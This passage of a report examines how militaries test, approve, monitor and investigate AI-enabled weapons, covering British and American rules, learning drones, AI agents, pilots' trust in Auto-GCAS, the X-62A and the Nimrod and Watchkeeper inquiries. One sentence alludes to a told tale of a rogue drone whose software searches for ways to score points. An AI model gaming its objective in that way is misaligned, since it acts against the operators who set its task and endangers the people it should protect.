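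These human-factors tests also show whether soldiers set the search area correctly, understand the warnings and know when the drone is outside its limits. The Ministry of Defence requires projects to involve users in design and testing, including after the AI is retrained. It also wants an analysis of which jobs belong to people and which to the machine. Under the same rules, training should cover rare cases that put crews under strain and help them adjust their trust to different conditions, which would have benefited the Patriot crews of 2003.

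The specialists who run these tests report to the project team. Their findings can force a redesign, but may also tempt the team to write "the operator will intervene" beside a hazard the engineers could not remove. Whoever accepts the safety case should ask how often real crews intervened.

### Weapons review and rules of engagement

Article 36 requires states that have joined Additional Protocol I, as Britain has, to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Military lawyers ask whether the drone would cause unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. To answer the second question, they need the results of the trials, because they cannot tell from a design drawing how often the drone will confuse a bus with a troop carrier.

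The lawyers may approve the drone with conditions, such as using it only where there is little civilian traffic. Their approval does not make every attack lawful. The commander who launches the drone still has to consider who is in the area, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive and what precautions are possible. He has to do this before launch, because he won't know which vehicle the drone will attack. If a refugee convoy may enter the area during the 40-minute flight, it isn't enough that the area was empty at launch.

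Rules of engagement turn these limits into orders. They might allow the drone only against armoured vehicles, in a marked area, for 20 minutes, with a working radio link. The Ministry of Defence tells teams to limit AI systems in space, time or function so that the teams can measure the risks better. Engineers can build some of the limits into the drone, such as making it turn back at the edge of the area, but others depend on people obeying orders. Senior commanders issue the rules, but a commander in the field applies them and makes the last decision before each launch. Field commanders may never have read the safety case, and a clear statement of the drone's tested limits would probably be more useful to them than the full document.

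### Who approves the drone in Britain

By this stage the project has a hazard analysis, a safety case, trial reports, human-factors results and a legal review. JSP 936 also requires approval at a level that depends on ethical risk. A project that the team rates "critical" goes to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. A "major" one goes to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves large investments. The Army itself can approve projects with moderate or minor risks. AI that helps to deliver lethal force gets special attention, so the drone would probably need approval at a senior level.

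This scheme has a weakness because the team bases the rating on the risk that remains when its safeguards work as intended. A team that is too optimistic about its abort button could give the drone a lower rating and send it to a less senior official, who may be less likely to question whether the button will work.

The Ministry of Defence admits that JSP 936 describes an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. It says teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. The published part contains the requirements. Part 2 is an ethical risk assessment toolkit that is not open to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page that accompanies a set of cards on military AI ethics. The ministry meant to develop Part 2 during 2024. It also promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so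 a review is due in November 2026, but it does not appear to have published a revised version.

Each of 17 organisations within defence, from the Royal Navy to the Ministry of Defence Police, has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to see that it follows the policy. In *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on their work, the ministry called its implementation of the policy "formative". Every officer named a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people as the most significant challenge. Turning the policy into practical guidance for particular uses was still under way, and organisations wanted more consistent contract terms. The ministry also judged that its level of governance matched its level of AI activity, but outsiders cannot easily check that.

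These officers make sure that other people have developed, tested and certified the AI systems, and they submit an annual statement backed by evidence that auditors can inspect. The "responsible AI" officer vouches only for the process around a soldier's drone, though the soldier might reasonably assume that the officer has vouched for the drone itself. If too few qualified people are available to run that process, the paperwork could be complete even though nobody with the right skills has examined the image model.

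Buying more expertise will not be easy either. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) argues that judging whether AI works as intended takes specialists, and that Britain's recent reforms made procurement faster but may not have addressed this need. It recommends new kinds of contract and a larger market of trusted firms that can check AI.

### The American directive

If the US Army bought the same drone, it would follow Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). One of its purposes is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures in such weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's primer on the rules, tests must show that the drone works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and tries to defeat it. They must also show that it completes its attack within the time and area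 the commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks the operator for further instructions.

Senior officials then have to approve it twice. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering decide whether formal development can begin. Before the Army can field the drone, the first two must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, such as crew-supervised guns that defend a ship against missiles. Because the American rule names the officials in advance, a project team has less room to seek approval from somebody junior than in Britain, where the level of approval depends on how a team rates the risk.

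The 2023 version lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense reported that it added a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a working group to help projects through them, but no major new limits on development. The presidential memorandum that ordered another update in June 2026 also requires a review every year. According to CSIS, the directive has never had a fixed schedule for revision before. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for a more limited update of the directive's definitions. Until the Pentagon publishes a new text, the 2023 rules remain the best guide to what it requires.

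Other American changes affect who does the testing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare. A Pentagon office for unmanned systems handles technology development and related tests, while a joint task force handles operational testing, training and deployment, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests. People who use a weapon know best what a realistic test looks like. But if the organisation that tests drones also has to show that it is fielding them quickly, its testers may find it harder to report that one isn't ready.

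Hegseth has already shortened the process for weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, in a memorandum signed on 28 September, he told the services not to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. He also told them to complete legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. If tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim approval while the longer paperwork continues. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported on 10 November that Hegseth had reissued the guidance, so some details may have changed. These rules would not apply to the imagined attack drone, because it attacks vehicles.

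In early 2026 the Pentagon clashed with the AI company Anthropic, which refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Lawfulness is only one of the three things an army needs to know, and a use can be lawful in principle even if nobody has shown that the model is reliable enough for it.

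### When the drone goes on learning

So far the imagined drone has changed only when engineers updated it. Suppose instead that it learns in service, adjusting its image model after each mission. The Army could test it thoroughly in March and find that it behaves differently by June, though no one decided to change it. Two drones from the same box might also learn different things and no longer behave alike.

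The Ministry of Defence told the Lords committee that a substantial change to a weapon would trigger a new weapons review. It was also considering "in-field assessments" to check such systems in service. Deciding what counts as substantial is difficult, because retraining may change what a drone attacks without changing any line of its program. The American rule about a "material change" to counter-drone weapons has the same problem. A team could judge a change by its effect on behaviour, showing the old and new models the same 10,000 pictures and counting how often their decisions differ. If the decisions differed on 200 pictures, and 150 of those showed ambulances, the change would be substantial even if the update looked small.

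The law is of limited help. Article 36 applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, but it does not set a timetable for later reviews or specify when a weapon that has changed itself counts as new. No outside body checks that states carry out their reviews, and states do not have to publish them. Commanders must still follow the laws of war in every attack, but they can't take sensible precautions if the drone's behaviour has changed since their last briefing. Lawyers could partly address this by approving only some kinds of learning. For example, they might let the drone learn better routes around hills but forbid it to learn new targets without a fresh review.

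The Ministry of Defence requires teams to monitor an AI system's performance in use and to check that conditions remain within those it was designed to operate in. If the system behaves unacceptably, they must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. According to the Congressional Research Service, American rules require new tests if machine learning changes how a weapon operates.

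Monitoring can take a long time to reveal a problem. Suppose learning raises the drone's failure rate from one flight in 100 to one in 20. The Army would have about a 36% chance of seeing no failures in the next 20 flights. It would need 59 flights without a failure to rule out the higher rate with 95% confidence. The drone also destroys itself when it attacks. Unless it transmits pictures until the last moment, or someone inspects the wreckage, the Army may never find out what it hit. A drone that learns from its missions could then learn from its mistakes as though they were successes.

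The simplest answer is to forbid drones from learning in the field. The Army could collect video from every mission, retrain the model at a base, test it and send the same new version to all its drones. The drones would adapt more slowly to new camouflage, but the Army would know which version its crews were flying and what tests that version had passed.

### AI agents in headquarters

Testing is even harder for AI agents, programs built around a general AI model that plan their own steps, use other software and remember earlier work. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to search intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Such an agent is a decision-support system, but it could suggest where a crew should send the drone.

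Richard and colleagues asked whether existing methods could support such promises. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions, all of which are less reliable for agents. Testers assume, for instance, that they can specify a system's inputs, that it behaves much the same way each time, and that evidence about it stays valid. But an agent chooses which sources to consult, so testers cannot list its inputs beforehand. It also keeps memories, so it is not quite the same system in the 299th exercise as in the first, which undermines calculations that rely on repeated trials.

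Agents also work in long chains, where each step uses the result of the one before. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a ten-step chain correctly only about 90% of the time, assuming errors are independent and nobody corrects them. The real figure could be better or worse, since an early mistake may cause errors in every later step. Several agents together can also produce a bad plan even if each does its own part correctly.

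For these reasons, Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods cannot support a broad claim that an agent system is safe or reliable. They think narrower claims are possible as methods mature. Testers could limit the agent to a defined mission, judge the steps it took as well as its final answer, build in rules that it can't break and measure how much its behaviour varies from run to run. Some evidence would come only after the system entered service, so the decision to field it would need renewing. Evidence would have an expiry date, and a named person would be responsible for whatever remained uncertain.

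The paper is a preprint that reviews published practice, and the researchers did not test an agent. Armed forces may have better methods that they keep secret. The paper also excludes simpler machine learning, so its conclusions do not carry over directly to the drone's image model, which has no memory and does one job. But the idea of an expiry date would suit the drone too, especially if the enemy changes camouflage every few months.

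Richard and colleagues left one of the eight assumptions for later work, that a person can supervise the system effectively. They argue that testers must first establish how consistently an agent performs, because operators can't judge how much to rely on it until they know what standard of performance to expect.

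## Does evidence of safety make operators trust a weapon?

Thorough testing may not make the soldiers who launch a new drone trust it more. No public study seems to follow operators' trust in an autonomous weapon from its first trials into service. The closest military evidence comes from a device on American fighters that takes the controls from the pilot to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. It isn't a weapon, but pilots entrust their lives to it and can switch it off, and researchers interviewed them about it before and after it entered service.

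### How the system takes control

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have passed out under high acceleration, lost their sense of which way is up, or focused on something else. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Earlier devices only warned the pilot, which did not help if the pilot was unconscious, and they were prone to false alarms.

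The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) acts without pilot input. It combines the aircraft's position, flight path and performance with a digital map of the terrain, and calculates how long the pilot has before even the hardest pull-up would come too late. When only 1.5 seconds remain, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system.

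The trigger is a time because height alone doesn't show how much danger a jet is in. A jet flying level 150 metres above flat ground is in no danger, while one diving at 125 metres a second from the same height may be unable to recover. In that dive, a jet would lose about 190 metres of height in 1.5 seconds.

Engineers based the figure on how pilots behave. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up at the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety. The ratings showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, call the result a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when a pilot would no longer find an automatic pull-up annoying and the last moment when one would work.

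The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, to avoid interfering with the mission, and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots switch off a device that keeps interrupting them. Suppose 600 F-16s each fly 200 times a year, and the system pulls up needlessly once in every 1,000 flights. Pilots would experience 120 needless pull-ups a year, compared with roughly two real saves at the rate recorded so far.

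If a system could stop 98% of these crashes but half the pilots switched it off, it would stop about 49%. A less sensitive one that could stop 90%, and that 98% of pilots left on, would stop 88%. (Both sums assume that pilots who switch it off are as likely to crash as the rest.)

### What the pilots thought of it

Pilots put up "fierce resistance" to Auto-GCAS despite its potential to save their lives, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a briefing from a society of air safety investigators. Some decision-makers also believed that good pilots don't crash and so wouldn't need it.

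Koltai, Ho and colleagues recorded that belief in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, a study of 15 test pilots who had flown with the system. Eleven of them marked their initial and latest trust on a graph like Lee and See's. They tended to start below the diagonal, trusting the system too little, and finish just under it. The pilots said their training had taught them to be sceptical of new equipment until it proved itself.

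The pilots also judged the system by the people behind it. Most strongly agreed that they trusted its engineers and managers, and some trusted the system more, even before flying it, because they thought well of the team. They were more willing to believe a fellow pilot than a manager or an engineer. But several thought that Auto-GCAS would be good for their colleagues and that they were too competent to need it themselves, and a pilot who thinks this way may leave the system off even after accepting every test result.

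The study has limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. The pilots had worked on developing the system, which may have biased them in its favour, and they marked their initial trust from memory. Lyons and colleagues appear to have interviewed the same 15 pilots, so their paper examines the same evidence more closely but doesn't test it independently.

They found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it did not raise false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability, the two arrowheads on the cockpit display that converge as a pull-up approaches, and its use of the same pull-up that the Air Force teaches pilots.

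For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues then interviewed F-16 pilots in ordinary service. In the first year, these pilots generally welcomed the system and seemed to trust it about as much as it deserved. They tended to blame faults on hardware, which may help explain why a fault did not ruin their opinion of the whole system. The researchers had not expected the system's reputation to survive activations so well.

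### Test data, experience and stories of saves

The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) reported that the Air Force Safety Center had credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s by April 2022. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots saved in 12 F-16s. If these are the same 12 aircraft, the total is 15 aircraft and 16 pilots, since an F-22 has one seat. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, which is probably an older count.

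Each "save" depends on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, but in some cases there is little doubt. In May 2016 a foreign student training with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out during a hard turn. His F-16 was heading for the ground when Auto-GCAS rolled it upright and began to pull up, and he came round in time to help. AOPA's *automation saves another pilot* reports that the Air Force released the cockpit footage, so any pilot could watch it.

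None of the studies measured whether test data, personal experience or stories of saves did most to change minds. Experience seems to have mattered most to the test pilots, particularly of the system leaving them alone. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey of similar technology, notes that knowing the system was 98% reliable increased their trust. But they had also seen that reliability in testing, so nobody can tell how much the number alone would have increased it. The number is also easy to misread. It is the share of past crashes that the system should have been able to prevent, and it doesn't measure how often the system would interrupt a pilot who was in no danger.

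Stories probably counted for more with pilots in ordinary service. Ho and colleagues found that these pilots trusted the system partly because it had saved lives. Only four saves had been confirmed by 2017, so nearly all of the pilots must have heard about them second-hand.

Stories can also mislead. Koltai and colleagues came across gossip that Auto-GCAS had failed on an aircraft that crashed, but that aircraft didn't have the system. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had flown with something else. A film of a dramatic rescue doesn't show how often the system interferes with the pilot.

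Lockheed Martin quotes a test pilot, Lieutenant Colonel Tucker Hamilton, saying that "Auto GCAS saves lives". Hamilton later told the tale of a rogue drone that led to the question Copinger-Symes answered. Pilots who heard both from him might reasonably have believed both, since the first is about a device with one narrow job and the second is about software that searches for ways to score points.

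More fleets are adopting the system. The US Navy is to install it on its F/A-18E/F and EA-18 aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Israel will soon have it on its F-16s, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported in December. These decisions show that air forces have confidence in the system, but they are weaker evidence that pilots do.

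Auto-GCAS is unusually easy to trust, partly because the terrain it avoids is mapped and doesn't move. A pilot who flies low for a year without an unwanted pull-up has tested the system on every flight, and when it does act, the result is obvious. An attack drone, however, faces an enemy who is trying to fool it, and the soldier who launches it may never learn what it hit.

### The Secretary's flight

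The X-62A is an F-16 modified so that experimental software, including AI, can fly it, with a safety pilot on board who can take over. On 2 May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, sat in the front seat while an AI flew mock combat against a crewed F-16 over California. Afterwards he told reporters that he had seen enough to trust such an AI to decide whether to launch weapons.

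The flight showed that the software could handle a real aircraft, with real sensors and turbulence, and that the most senior civilian in the Air Force would risk his life on it. The French supervisor who had to jump with parachutes that his machine had packed also risked his life, but he had nobody beside him to step in if the parachute failed.

One flight is very weak evidence of reliability. By the formula for counting trials without a failure, a single success rules out only failure rates above 95%, and even 20 straight successes would leave open a rate of nearly 14%. A record of how often safety pilots had to take over, and why, would be far more useful to a squadron commander. Mock combat also tests how well the AI can fly, but not whether it can tell a hostile aircraft from a friendly one whose IFF has failed, as the Tornado's had. Kendall's conclusion about launching weapons therefore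 went well beyond what he had seen.

Later research on the aircraft has addressed a more modest question, how to keep whatever is flying it within safe limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes work on the X-62A with control barrier functions, a mathematical way of correcting unsafe commands. In a simple case, let h be the aircraft's height above a minimum altitude. The software allows any command that satisfies

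dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate of climb and α is a constant that engineers choose. If α is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 metres above the minimum may descend at up to 100 metres a second. At 100 metres it may descend at only 10 metres a second, and at the minimum it may not descend at all. A smaller α makes the software step in earlier, which brings back the problem of annoying the pilot.

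Such a filter could make an AI pilot easier to trust, because its human colleagues would only need to know what the filter will stop it from doing, not what it will do next. This helps with altitude, where engineers can write down the limit, but not with judging whether a van is carrying soldiers or schoolchildren, because nobody has an equation for that.

### Equipment, comrades and machines that adapt

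Roff and Danks, in *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, argue that more test results may not be enough, because some autonomous weapons do not suit either of the ways in which soldiers now trust. They have in mind machines that respond to changing situations and make plans beyond their immediate goal, which they expected in the near future. A Phalanx gun does neither. Their argument runs as follows:

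1. Soldiers need only "thin" trust in equipment. They have to know what it will do in familiar conditions, and they can learn this by using it. Nobody asks a rifle for its reasons.
2. Soldiers need "thick" trust in one another. Battles change quickly and training cannot cover every situation, so they have to understand why a comrade acts, in order to judge what he will do in a new one.
3. A weapon that adapts may do something new even in familiar conditions, so soldiers can't be sure what it will do.
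4. It does not have human beliefs and desires, so soldiers are unlikely to know why it does things either.
5. With current training and doctrine, soldiers will therefore struggle to trust such weapons. Paradoxically, the more autonomous the weapon, the less they will trust it.

The second step is open to doubt. A soldier often has to rely on people whose reasons he doesn't know, such as a replacement who arrived that morning or a foreign pilot he has only heard on the radio. He trusts them because an army he respects has trained them and because they will have to answer for what they do. If that is enough for trusting people, a soldier's trust in a machine could rest partly on the organisation that tested it, much as the test pilots trusted Auto-GCAS partly because they respected its engineers. However, a stranger fears death as the soldier does and has the same idea of what a school looks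 like, so he is easier to predict than a machine with the same certificates.

The third step depends on how much freedom the weapon has. Suppose a drone is limited to attacking armoured vehicles in a marked valley. The soldiers using it can't predict which vehicle it will choose, but if the limits hold, they can know it won't attack anything outside the valley. Thin trust in the limits would then be enough for soldiers positioned outside the valley, but not for a farmer inside it, because the drone still has to tell his tractor from a troop carrier.

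Narrowing the task therefore answers Roff and Danks largely by avoiding the kind of weapon they describe. Auto-GCAS is an extreme example of a narrow task. Most of the test pilots said they would accept a computer that did the whole job and then told them what it had done, level 7 on a ten-point scale of automation. The whole job was a single familiar manoeuvre, so their answer does little to contradict the claim that more autonomy means less trust. If engineers let software learn its own manoeuvres, as *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explores, those manoeuvres might be less familiar to pilots.

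Roff and Danks suggest three remedies. Each weapon could have a specialist handler, as a military dog has. The whole unit could train with the weapon, perhaps starting with low-stakes missions. Armies could also develop and buy weapons in a new way, so that everyone understands what the weapons are for. Roff and Danks think armies may need all three.

The comparison with dogs is good because a handler learns a dog's habits over months without sharing its reasons. *Trust or Bust*, a review of research on autonomous weapons (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), describes trust in such a weapon as a matter of seeing it as either a tool or a moral agent. But soldiers manage to work with dogs, which are neither tools nor moral agents.

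But long joint training works only if the weapon stays the same. A handler who has spent six months with one version of the software may know much less about the next, and one training ground will not show him how the weapon behaves in a city. He could finish the course much more confident but only slightly more knowledgeable. Joint training works better if the army also tells handlers what each update changed and retrains them when the changes are significant.

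### When people say one thing and do another

Operators who learn to trust a system in training may still not use it more. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) asked 17 serving military aviators to do four tasks at once in a simulator. The aviators could hand any of the tasks to automation, which was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% in others. They filled in one questionnaire about their general tendency to trust technology and another, after each trial, about their trust in this system.

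Aviators who tended to trust technology also said they trusted the system, but neither kind of trust predicted how much they used it. The task and their mental workload mattered more. They were more likely to hand over tasks that changed constantly, such as keeping a marker on target, and when their workload was high, they followed more of the system's prompts to switch automation on. Those who used automation more scored better, though they didn't feel less busy.

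Seventeen people are too few to rule out a moderate link between trust and use, and nobody's life depended on the result. The West Point cadets described earlier did rely less on an adviser when researchers had told them it was still in testing, so evidence about a system can affect what people do.

The gap that Ranes and colleagues found makes it hard to measure whether assurance has worked. Until recently, researchers could judge trust only by watching whether people relied on a system, so Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, validated a questionnaire for the American defence community. Watching behaviour alone would have missed the gap, but using only the questionnaire could be just as misleading, since a squadron might report high trust and still switch the system off over mountains.

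Explanations can affect stated trust and behaviour differently. The arrowheads on the Auto-GCAS display are a very simple explanation. They show the pilot that a pull-up is coming and roughly when. Test pilots said this helped them anticipate the system, and Lyons and colleagues count it among the reasons for the pilots' trust. But some pilots worried that others would use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they could fly. Three of the 15 said Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one admitted he already felt more comfortable flying lower.

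The test pilots disagreed about how to handle this. Those who test equipment during development mostly wanted the arrowheads off by default, while those who test it for operational use mostly wanted them on. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment to settle the matter, which would compare how low one group of pilots flew with the arrowheads and another group flew without them.

Training can likewise make operators' trust more accurate or leave them overconfident. Repeated experience brought the test pilots' trust closer to the system's actual reliability, but they had years of practice in doubting new equipment. Soldiers without that practice may rely on the machine too much after a short course, as Horowitz and Kahn's survey suggests.

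### Who gets to see the evidence

Few F-16 pilots will read the reports of the flights that produced the 1.5-second rule, but they fly aircraft whose behavior engineers changed using the results. Good assurance can lead operators to trust a system in this way even if nobody in the squadron reads its safety case, provided that they use the system often enough to notice the difference.

Crews of rarely used weapons don't have that experience, so someone has to give them the evidence. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, point out that users and regulators need different things from testing. An official who approves a drone may want to know that its rate of wrongful attacks is below one in 100 flights. The soldier using it needs to know whether it will work this afternoon, in fog, near a road with buses on it. If the trial report contains the answer but he receives only a certificate,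 the report doesn't help him.

American defence research has paid little attention to whether evidence of safety makes operators trust a weapon. In *Trusted Partners* (2021), Konaev, Huang and Chahal found that few military programmes on autonomy or AI studied trust between people and machines directly. Most tried to build trust into the machine by making it more reliable or easier to understand, which Konaev and colleagues consider necessary but not sufficient.

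The soldier does not need all of the evidence. He needs to know that the warhead is safe for the first 500 metres, but the circuit diagrams for the arming switch can stay with the engineers. Reading may not be enough to teach him the limits that he has to apply himself, so the army could let him fly the drone over a range with decoy tanks and old buses, in good weather and bad, and watch the recordings to see which targets it selected. He should be able to ask a soldier who took part in the trials what went wrong. He also needs some power to act on the answer, such as keeping the drone in its crate in fog, because otherwise it makes little practical difference whether he believes the evidence.

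## What do armed forces do after a weapon malfunctions or hits the wrong target?

Suppose a British Army attack drone on an exercise dives at a tractor instead of the old tanks it was meant to attack on a firing range. The soldier driving the tractor jumps clear and breaks an arm. The Army owns 200 more drones with the same software. Copinger-Symes told the Lords committee that after such a failure the forces stop using all similar systems until they find the cause. The ministry's rules, several of which it has revised since he spoke, leave more to individual judgement than his answer suggested.

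### The first two days

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Safety occurrence reporting and investigation* (2023), the officer responsible for the range should make the scene safe and quarantine the equipment to preserve evidence, unless the police or another authority has already taken control. For this drone, the officer would want to keep the wreckage, the soldier's controller and an exact copy of the software. If an engineer updated the software before it was copied, investigators might never be able to reproduce the mistake.

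The unit then telephones the Defence Accident Investigation Branch, which investigates safety failures across the armed forces without assigning blame. The unit should also call about near misses, such as the drone narrowly missing the driver. The Defence Accident Investigation Branch (2026) tells personnel, "If you are unsure whether an incident is worth reporting, report it anyway."

The unit then files a written report. Because the drone flies, the unit uses the aviation reporting system and its deadlines. Under the consultation draft of the Military Aviation Authority's *Occurrence Reporting and Management*, senior leaders get a short notice within an hour of a serious event. The full report is due within 24 hours for an accident and usually within 48 hours for anything less. The Authority issued the new edition of these rules in 2026.

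Soldiers who don't want to raise a problem with their superiors can use a confidential reporting scheme that guarantees anonymity if they want it. But those who leave their names off the report get no feedback, so they may help to fix the weapon without gaining any reason to trust it more.

The head of the investigation branch decides whether to send a team. It usually assesses the event within 48 hours and writes a short report, with legal advice, for the director general of the Defence Safety Authority. In a war zone, the investigators go to the nearest place that is secure enough and gives them access to the scene.

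### Who chooses the inquiry

The director general then decides how thoroughly to investigate. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA 01.4 Investigations* gives him or her two main options:

| | Service inquiry | Non-statutory inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Usually a panel of three, with expert support | Often one or two people |
| Civilian witnesses | The panel can seek orders compelling them to give evidence | Investigators cannot compel them |
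| Usual time to report | About 12 months | About 9 months |
| Publication | Usually online, with sensitive parts removed | Usually only on the ministry's intranet |

The power to compel civilians could matter a great deal for this drone, because the engineers who trained its image model work for the manufacturer.

Official accounts differ on when a service inquiry is compulsory. According to the ministry's 2023 guidance, the law requires one whenever a service person or civilian dies or is seriously injured. The Defence Safety Authority describes a narrower duty, which applies to service deaths if "anything of consequence may be learned" and to serious injuries only in certain circumstances. Under the Authority's account, the director general could probably choose whether to hold an inquiry into an injury such as a broken arm.

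The person who decides how fully to investigate weighs the injuries, the damage, the lost capability, the possible lessons, and the risk to the ministry's reputation if the media take an interest. A failure that somebody filmed might therefore get a fuller inquiry than one that drew less attention but offered more lessons.

The Defence Safety Authority's service inquiries are the only ones convened from outside the military chain of command. If the authority's director general decides against one, he or she can recommend that the Army hold its own inquiry but cannot order it. The panel is less independent than the authority because the services nominate its president, who is usually a lieutenant colonel or equivalent and may have to criticise decisions by much more senior officers.

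### From evidence to a finished repair

The panel delivers an initial report four to six weeks after it starts and briefs the director general every month. It can also issue an interim report at any time if it finds a way to prevent a repeat. The crews of the other 200 drones depend on these interim reports because the full findings take about a year.

British investigators look for several kinds of cause. In the tractor case, the immediate cause might be that the image model misclassified the tractor as a tank. Low sun could be a contributing factor because it made the error more likely. A full fuel can on the tractor could be an aggravating factor because it made the damage worse. The root cause might be a manager's decision years earlier to cut the budget for collecting pictures of farm vehicles.

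The police, not this inquiry, investigate whether anyone committed a crime. The two investigations can run in parallel if the inquiry's president and the police keep in close touch.

Once the director general has endorsed the report, anyone injured, or the family of anyone who died, receives a redacted copy, and the president can brief them. The report then goes to ministers, and a coroner holding an inquest gets the unredacted text. The heads of the services then distribute the findings internally, while officials prepare the public version.

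Each recommendation has an owner, who must send the investigation branch evidence that it has been carried out. The director general chairs meetings at least once a month to decide which recommendations to close. He or she can refuse to close one, but does not control the money needed to carry it out. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (2026), the leaders of the armed forces and of other parts of defence decide how to spend resources on reducing risks.

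The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 10* (2026), which took effect on 1 September, contains the most recent rules on learning from failures. It requires each part of defence to tell the relevant people, in a form they can understand, what actions it took after an event and whether those actions worked. This is the closest the procedure comes to the last step in the general's argument, that operators have to accept the repair. The director general closes a recommendation on evidence that its owner has carried it out, and nobody is required to ask the crews whether they would now launch the drone.

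The ministry's safety director, Emma Austen, wrote in the 2026 operating model that safety sustains the trust of "our allies, the public and Parliament". She did not list the general's soldiers, sailors and aviators, but she wrote that a good safety system lets defence "operate with confidence".

### What the Nimrod Review changed

Much of this system was developed in response to the loss of an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably touched a hot pipe. In his Nimrod Review, published in October 2009, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that a proper safety case could have prevented the loss.

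The Nimrod had a safety case, which BAE Systems had drawn up for the ministry. Haddon-Cave found that the people who worked on it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear when it handed over the work. The first step in the general's argument failed here, because the assurance work produced paperwork without showing whether the aircraft was safe. Crews who relied on the safety case therefore had poor grounds for trusting the aircraft.

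The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying independently. In 2015 it brought that body, its other safety regulators and the accident investigators together in the Defence Safety Authority. Haddon-Cave also wanted a culture in which people report problems, question assumptions and learn from mistakes. Seventeen years after his review, the ministry says only that "some" parts of defence have adopted his approach.

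He also blamed ten people by name, at the ministry, BAE Systems and the consultancy QinetiQ. A no-blame inquiry wouldn't do that, so the review that did most to shape British safety investigation was partly an accountability investigation.

### The Watchkeeper crashes

The Watchkeeper drone tested how the reformed system handled automation. The British Army used it for reconnaissance until 2025. It was unarmed and not AI-enabled in the modern sense, but it landed itself. Five Watchkeepers crashed in Britain or off its coast between October 2014 and June 2018.

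The first drone was coming in to land at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014. Its crew had switched on a "master override", which disabled some of the drone's built-in protections. Its computer registered a touchdown while the drone was still in the air. It then switched to the commands for an aircraft on the runway, and the drone crashed.

The service inquiry made recommendations about the landing logic because the computer had to detect a touchdown to determine when to stop flying. It also made recommendations about crew instructions and training, because the crew needed to understand that the override removed protections that could have stopped a bad landing.

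On 2 November 2015 another Watchkeeper crashed at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire after its computer registered a touchdown too early, as in the first crash. The ministry did not publish the inquiry into the first crash until 2016. Investigators can warn units privately before publication, but any warnings they gave did not prevent the second crash.

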